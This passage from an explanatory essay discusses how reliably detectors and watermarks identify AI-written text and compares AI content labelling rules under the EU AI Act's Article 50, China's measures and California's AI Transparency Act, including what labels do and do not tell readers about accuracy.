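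Partial AI use is harder to detect reliably. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled human essays "AI". But both can also label an essay "mixed", and counting that label as AI use raised their false-alarm rates. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts. A university that wants to catch partial AI use will wrongly accuse more students than one that looks only for essays written entirely by AI.

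General-purpose models have recently become good at this task too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested them on 860 documents, asking whether the prose and the ideas each came from a human or an AI system. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, and GPT-5.2, from 2025, 59%. The best current models get both right 91% of the time and almost never label a human's text as AI-generated. One of them, Sol, costs about $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

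A watermark can't answer the question about ideas. A model that answers it well could help a reader tell the pharmacist's translated advice from advice that a chatbot invented, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the figures. The June 2026 Code of Practice described detectors that work without marks as not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. These results make that judgement look less secure, at least for text.

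The two kinds of detector also make different kinds of false alarm. A person who doesn't know the key can match a watermark only by luck. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, two unrelated texts by the same innocent writer will both be flagged about one time in a million. A style detector flags people whose natural prose resembles an AI system's, so a writer it wrongly flags once is more likely to be flagged again. Dathathri and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. So if a style detector flags three essays by one student, the second and third flags add much less evidence than repeated watermark hits would.

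## Rules on marking and labelling AI content

Most readers can't test a text for a watermark, but a law can require others to tell them that AI was involved. The main law of this kind is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must mark what their systems generate so that software can detect it. Deployers, who use those systems in their work, must add a visible notice, but only to deepfakes and some published text.

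### What Article 50 requires

The providers' duty covers text, images, audio and video. The law's current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, excludes systems that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially change what a person put in. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also leave out source code and very short outputs, such as image captions.

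For deployers, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image or recording that resembles real people, places or events and that someone would mistake for authentic. Text needs a label if a deployer publishes it to inform the public on "matters of public interest". The Commission reads this phrase broadly. Its examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and a lifestyle article comparing diets for people with a particular disease. Fantasy novels don't count, nor do chatbot answers that only the person who asked can see. A page about paracetamol doses on a clinic's website presumably counts, since the Commission lists public health as a matter of public interest.

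Text escapes the labelling duty if it meets two conditions together. With the law's exact words in quotation marks, they are that

- the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control", and
- "a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for the publication of the content".

The law mostly doesn't apply to private individuals. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media in a personal capacity isn't a deployer unless they regularly earn money that way. The person who anonymously posted the paracetamol paragraph on a forum probably had no duty to label it.

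The labelling duty has applied in full since 2 August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems on the market before that date until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made or texts they published before August. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

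The European Commission and the AI Board consider the Code of Practice of June 2026 an adequate way for companies that sign it to show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Companies that haven't signed must obey the same law and show in some other way that they do. The Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July, aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

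### A mark that the reader cannot test

Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected groups, so most readers can't check for themselves whether a text carries Claude's mark. The European Commission's guidelines seem to require more. The Commission explains there that marking alone doesn't satisfy the law, and that a provider must also make a means of detection available to the people who may see the content. But the Code allows restrictions like Anthropic's for now, and they are presumably lawful because the Commission has accepted the Code. For images, the Code calls for public detectors wherever the public may see the content.

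If the public could use every detector, a reader who didn't know which system might have written a text would have to try them one by one. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their mistakes are independent, a human text has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged by at least one. Freshfields, a law firm, describes ways the Code tries to spare people this search. For example, a provider can embed a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, or several providers can share one detector.

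A hidden mark can help a reader if someone else detects it and tells her. A social media company could check each upload and show a notice when it finds a mark. EU law doesn't require this, because a platform that only hosts other people's content isn't a deployer. The Commission only encourages platforms to keep the marks intact. A fact-checker can also test a suspicious article and publish the result, but fact-checkers will test very few of the articles that people read.

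The mark might also make publishers more honest if hiding AI use could bring a large fine. In an earlier example, an outlet that hid its AI use did better than one that disclosed it as long as the chance of exposure was below one in three. Suppose that regulators test one article in ten and the detector recognises 40% of AI-generated texts. The chance of exposure is then 4% per article, which is far too low on its own to make disclosure the better choice. A detected mark doesn't prove that an unlabelled article broke the law, because an editor may have reviewed it, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask the publisher about any such review.

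### Who checked the text and who answers for it

The editorial exemption changes what a label means. If every professional publisher obeyed the law and labelled only what it had to, a label on an article about medicines would mean that an AI system wrote or altered it and that nobody had both checked it properly and taken responsibility for it. An unlabelled article would be one that a person had written or checked. For someone looking for a safe dose, this distinction is more useful than whether a person or an AI wrote the words. It also fits what people already assume, since readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments reacted to a bare "AI-generated" label as though no human had been involved.

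The European Commission sets a fairly demanding standard for human review. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, nor does review by a second AI system. The exemption lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. The exemption therefore requires both an answerable person and a check that makes the text more likely to be right. Critics of the assurance view would approve, since they doubt that taking responsibility is enough alone.

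If the blogger runs his blog as a business, he would have to label the chatbot's paragraph on paracetamol when he publishes it without reading it, but the pharmacist who checks every figure would not need a label. If she writes her advice in Polish and an AI system translates it into English, she doesn't need a label as long as someone competent reviews the translation, because the Commission lists reviewed translations among its examples of exempt text. She has to label the translation if nobody compares it with the original, which is reasonable because a mistranslation could be dangerous.

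Outsiders can't easily tell whether a review took place. Under the Code, publishers without established editorial procedures must write down their review policy and the staff they assign to it, but they don't have to document each review. A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose publishers properly check 600 of the 1,000 AI-generated articles they publish and leave the other 400 unchecked, and that 5% of the checked articles and 20% of the unchecked ones are wrong.

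| How many unchecked articles carry a label | Wrong among labelled | Wrong among unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 20% | 5% |
| 200, because some publishers only pretend to check | 20% | 9% |
| None | no labelled articles | 11% |

Even with cheating on this scale, a labelled article is more than twice as likely to be wrong as an unlabelled one. The label becomes even less informative if careful publishers also attach it to work they have checked, as the newsrooms in the Trusting News project did. If they labelled all 600 checked articles and the cheats labelled only 200 of the others, 9% of the labelled articles would be wrong, compared with 20% of the unlabelled ones. Readers who took the label as a warning would then distrust the more reliable articles.

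Article 50 also doesn't cover careless writing by people who don't use AI. If someone writes a page on paracetamol from memory and gets the dose limit wrong, the page needs no label. Under the exemption, who checked a text matters only if AI was involved, though a reader might reasonably want to know who checked any text.

Deepfakes have no such exemption, and they shouldn't. An editor can vouch for a sentence by checking whether it is true. But even if the editor knows that a street flooded, a generated picture of the flood isn't a record of it, and viewers would mistake it for one.

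### China and California

China's labelling measures have been in force since 1 September 2025 and go further than the EU's in two respects. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated text, speech and images, with no exemption for work that an editor has checked. They also require platforms to check for hidden marks. If a file's metadata shows that AI generated it, the platform must tell viewers. If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

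These grades show how sure the platform is that AI was involved, which is useful when a detector might be wrong, but they don't show how reliable the content is. A hospital's carefully checked leaflet could carry the firmest label and a dangerous rumour the weakest. A missing label means more in China than in the EU, because Chinese platforms have to look for marks.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that its first duties began on 2 August, the same day as Article 50. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer the public a free tool to detect it. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the duties don't cover text,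 even though the Act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that generate text.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visible label | On deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | On many kinds of AI content | Only if the user wants one |
| Hidden mark must name the provider | No, but the Code encourages it | Yes, by name or code | Yes, where feasible, with system, version and time |
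| Exemption for reviewed text | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Platforms must look for marks | No | Yes | Large ones, from January 2027 |

The Californian disclosure comes closest to giving readers the detail that a bare "AI-generated" label omits. It must, where feasible, include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier (Mayer Brown, 2025). Unfortunately, California requires it for the kinds of content where those details matter least, and not for text. Once viewers know that a video of a bribe is AI-generated, they gain little from knowing which system made it. Naming the system would be much more useful to someone reading a chatbot's answer about voting deadlines, because error rates differ so much between systems.

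The Act may soon change. TechInformed describes a bill, SB 1000, that would remove the optional visible label, drop the million-user threshold and replace the detector with a different tool. On 10 August 2026, the bill was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly, where it needed a two-thirds majority.

### One label for very different content

The EU offers publishers a free set of icons. One reads "AI generated", another "AI modified", and a third has only the letters "AI", so that publishers can add their own explanation. According to the Code, tests in several member states found that icons with a word were clearer and easier to notice than those without. The distinction between "generated" and "modified" is most useful for pictures, where a viewer needs to know whether AI generated the whole scene or changed part of a real one.

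Neither word indicates how likely the content is to be wrong. Suppose AI writes equal numbers of storm warnings, council summaries and diet articles, and that without review, 2% of the warnings, 10% of the summaries and 30% of the articles contain an error. A reader who knows only that 14% of labelled texts contain an error will be seven times too suspicious of the storm warning and less than half as suspicious as she should be of the diet article. In practice she can see what a text is about, so one label could work reasonably well if she knew the error rate for each subject, but hardly anyone knows these rates.

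The drafters might answer that labels were never meant to do this, since the Code describes labelling as a safeguard "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content". That seems right, but the experiments on headlines and posts show that readers will use the label as such information anyway. The European Commission isn't entirely consistent about this. It hopes that people who know they are dealing with a chatbot will "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly", which they can do only if they know how reliable the chatbot is.

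### Other ways to label

One alternative is to label misleading content whatever its origin. A real photograph of one flood with a caption about another would get a warning, and an accurate AI-generated diagram wouldn't. Such a label bears directly on whether to believe the content. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, labelling a headline as false lowered its accuracy rating more than three times as much as labelling it as AI-generated. But checking whether each item is misleading takes time, and readers may trust whatever the fact-checkers haven't reached, whereas an AI system can mark its output as soon as it produces it. Labels based on fact-checking are probably worth the wait for false claims that spread widely, but they can't replace AI marks on the millions of items that nobody will ever check.

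Graded labels would vary with the risk. The EU already does something like this by singling out deepfakes and public-interest text, and signatories to the Code are asked to consider whether the setting is sensitive, as in medicine or finance. A finer scale based on accuracy would be hard to maintain. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models nearly halved from one model to the next, so a grade could be out of date within months. Grading by the harm an error could do is simpler, because a leaflet that recommends an overdose is dangerous whichever model wrote it. This kind of label would help readers decide how carefully to check a text, but not how far to believe it.

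A more informative label would name the system and describe the human check, for example: "Drafted by Claude Opus 5.5. A pharmacist checked the doses against NHS guidance on 1 December." Readers could look up the system's record and might recognise the standard the pharmacist used. They could also see what the pharmacist did not check, such as whether the page had left anything out. The March draft of the Code (European Commission, 2026) reported promising evidence for a similar idea, an icon that opens a second layer with details of what AI had changed. The final Code encourages this layer but does not require it.

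Detailed labels can reduce trust in news, and readers often miss details hidden behind an icon. Readers also have to take the publisher's word for the description. But if a publisher falsely claimed that a specific check was done, a journalist or regulator could investigate that more easily than a missing label. For text on medicines, law or voting, this design seems the best of the four if the main facts are visible without a click.

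Signed credentials mark authentic recordings instead of AI content. An amendment to California's Act will require camera and phone manufacturers to let users embed a hidden record of the device in their recordings, starting with devices made from 2028. The earlier bribery example had 45 genuine videos and 45 fakes. If 15 of the genuine videos carry a valid camera credential and no fake does, viewers can be nearly certain that those 15 are genuine, and a politician can't easily dismiss them. Each of the other 75 videos then has a 40% chance of being genuine, down from 50%. If 40 of the genuine videos carry credentials, the chance for an unsigned video falls to 10%.

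Credentials therefore help people who have them and disadvantage people who don't. The five remaining genuine videos might come from witnesses with old phones, or from people who turned the feature off for fear of being traced. A credential also doesn't prove that the events in a video happened, since someone can point a camera that signs its footage at a screen showing a deepfake. Still, credentials work without forgers' cooperation, which labels and watermarks mostly depend on. Someone who wants to fake a video of a bribe can choose a generator that adds no mark, but can't easily produce a camera maker's signature.

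### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Someone could accept that AI origin is a poor guide to accuracy and still want a law requiring disclosure for other reasons. The European Commission gives several, including personal autonomy, human dignity, consumer protection and intellectual property.

The argument from autonomy is that people may care where content came from for its own sake. A widow who receives a letter of condolence may want to know whether her friend wrote it, even if every sentence in it is true. If the friend hides that a chatbot wrote it, she can't decide for herself how much that matters. The same applies to readers who would rather spend their time or money on human work.

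It is hard to decide how far this argument extends. Readers may also care whether a politician used a speechwriter, or what country an author comes from, but few people think the law should make every writer disclose those things. Disclosing an author's nationality would mostly serve prejudice. An AI system has no obvious claim to protection from prejudice, but people who use one to write in a second language do, and a label could lead readers to think less of them. The argument is stronger where content imitates a particular person's voice or face, because disclosure then helps protect that person's identity as well as satisfying the audience's curiosity.

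Article 50 only partly follows the argument. It exempts text that an editor has reviewed, so readers may not learn whether a human wrote it. This would be a serious gap if readers had a general right to know about AI authorship, but the exemption makes sense if the purpose is to protect them from unchecked text.

Compulsory labels also interfere with what people want to express. In 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of another state law, this one on election deepfakes, that required labels even on satire. One objection was that a label of the required size would have filled the entire screen of the video at issue. The EU also requires disclosure when an evidently satirical or artistic work contains a deepfake, but it lets the maker put the disclosure somewhere it doesn't spoil the work, such as the credits or an exhibition leaflet.

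Hidden marks can help investigators trace abuse. If hundreds of fake pornographic images carry marks from one company's system, the company can find out how its safeguards failed, and the police know whom to ask for records. California's unique identifier and the reference number that China requires in metadata would both help with this. The same information could also expose a dissident or a whistleblower. California tries to prevent this by forbidding its public detectors to reveal personal provenance data, and the Code lets companies choose whether to log what their systems generate. Tracing will mostly catch careless criminals, because careful ones can avoid marks by running a freely available model on their own computers.

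Researchers can use hidden marks even when a negative result is weak evidence about any single text. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 1,606 of 10,000 texts. A researcher who knows that it flags 40% of AI-generated texts and 0.1% of human ones can work out that about 4,000 of the 10,000 are AI-generated, without knowing which ones. She could use such estimates to track how the amount of AI-generated news changes from year to year, or whether it rises before elections. The estimate depends heavily on how many systems add marks. If the detector flags only 20% of AI-generated texts because fewer of them carry a mark, the same 1,606 flagged texts would mean that about 8,000 are AI-generated.
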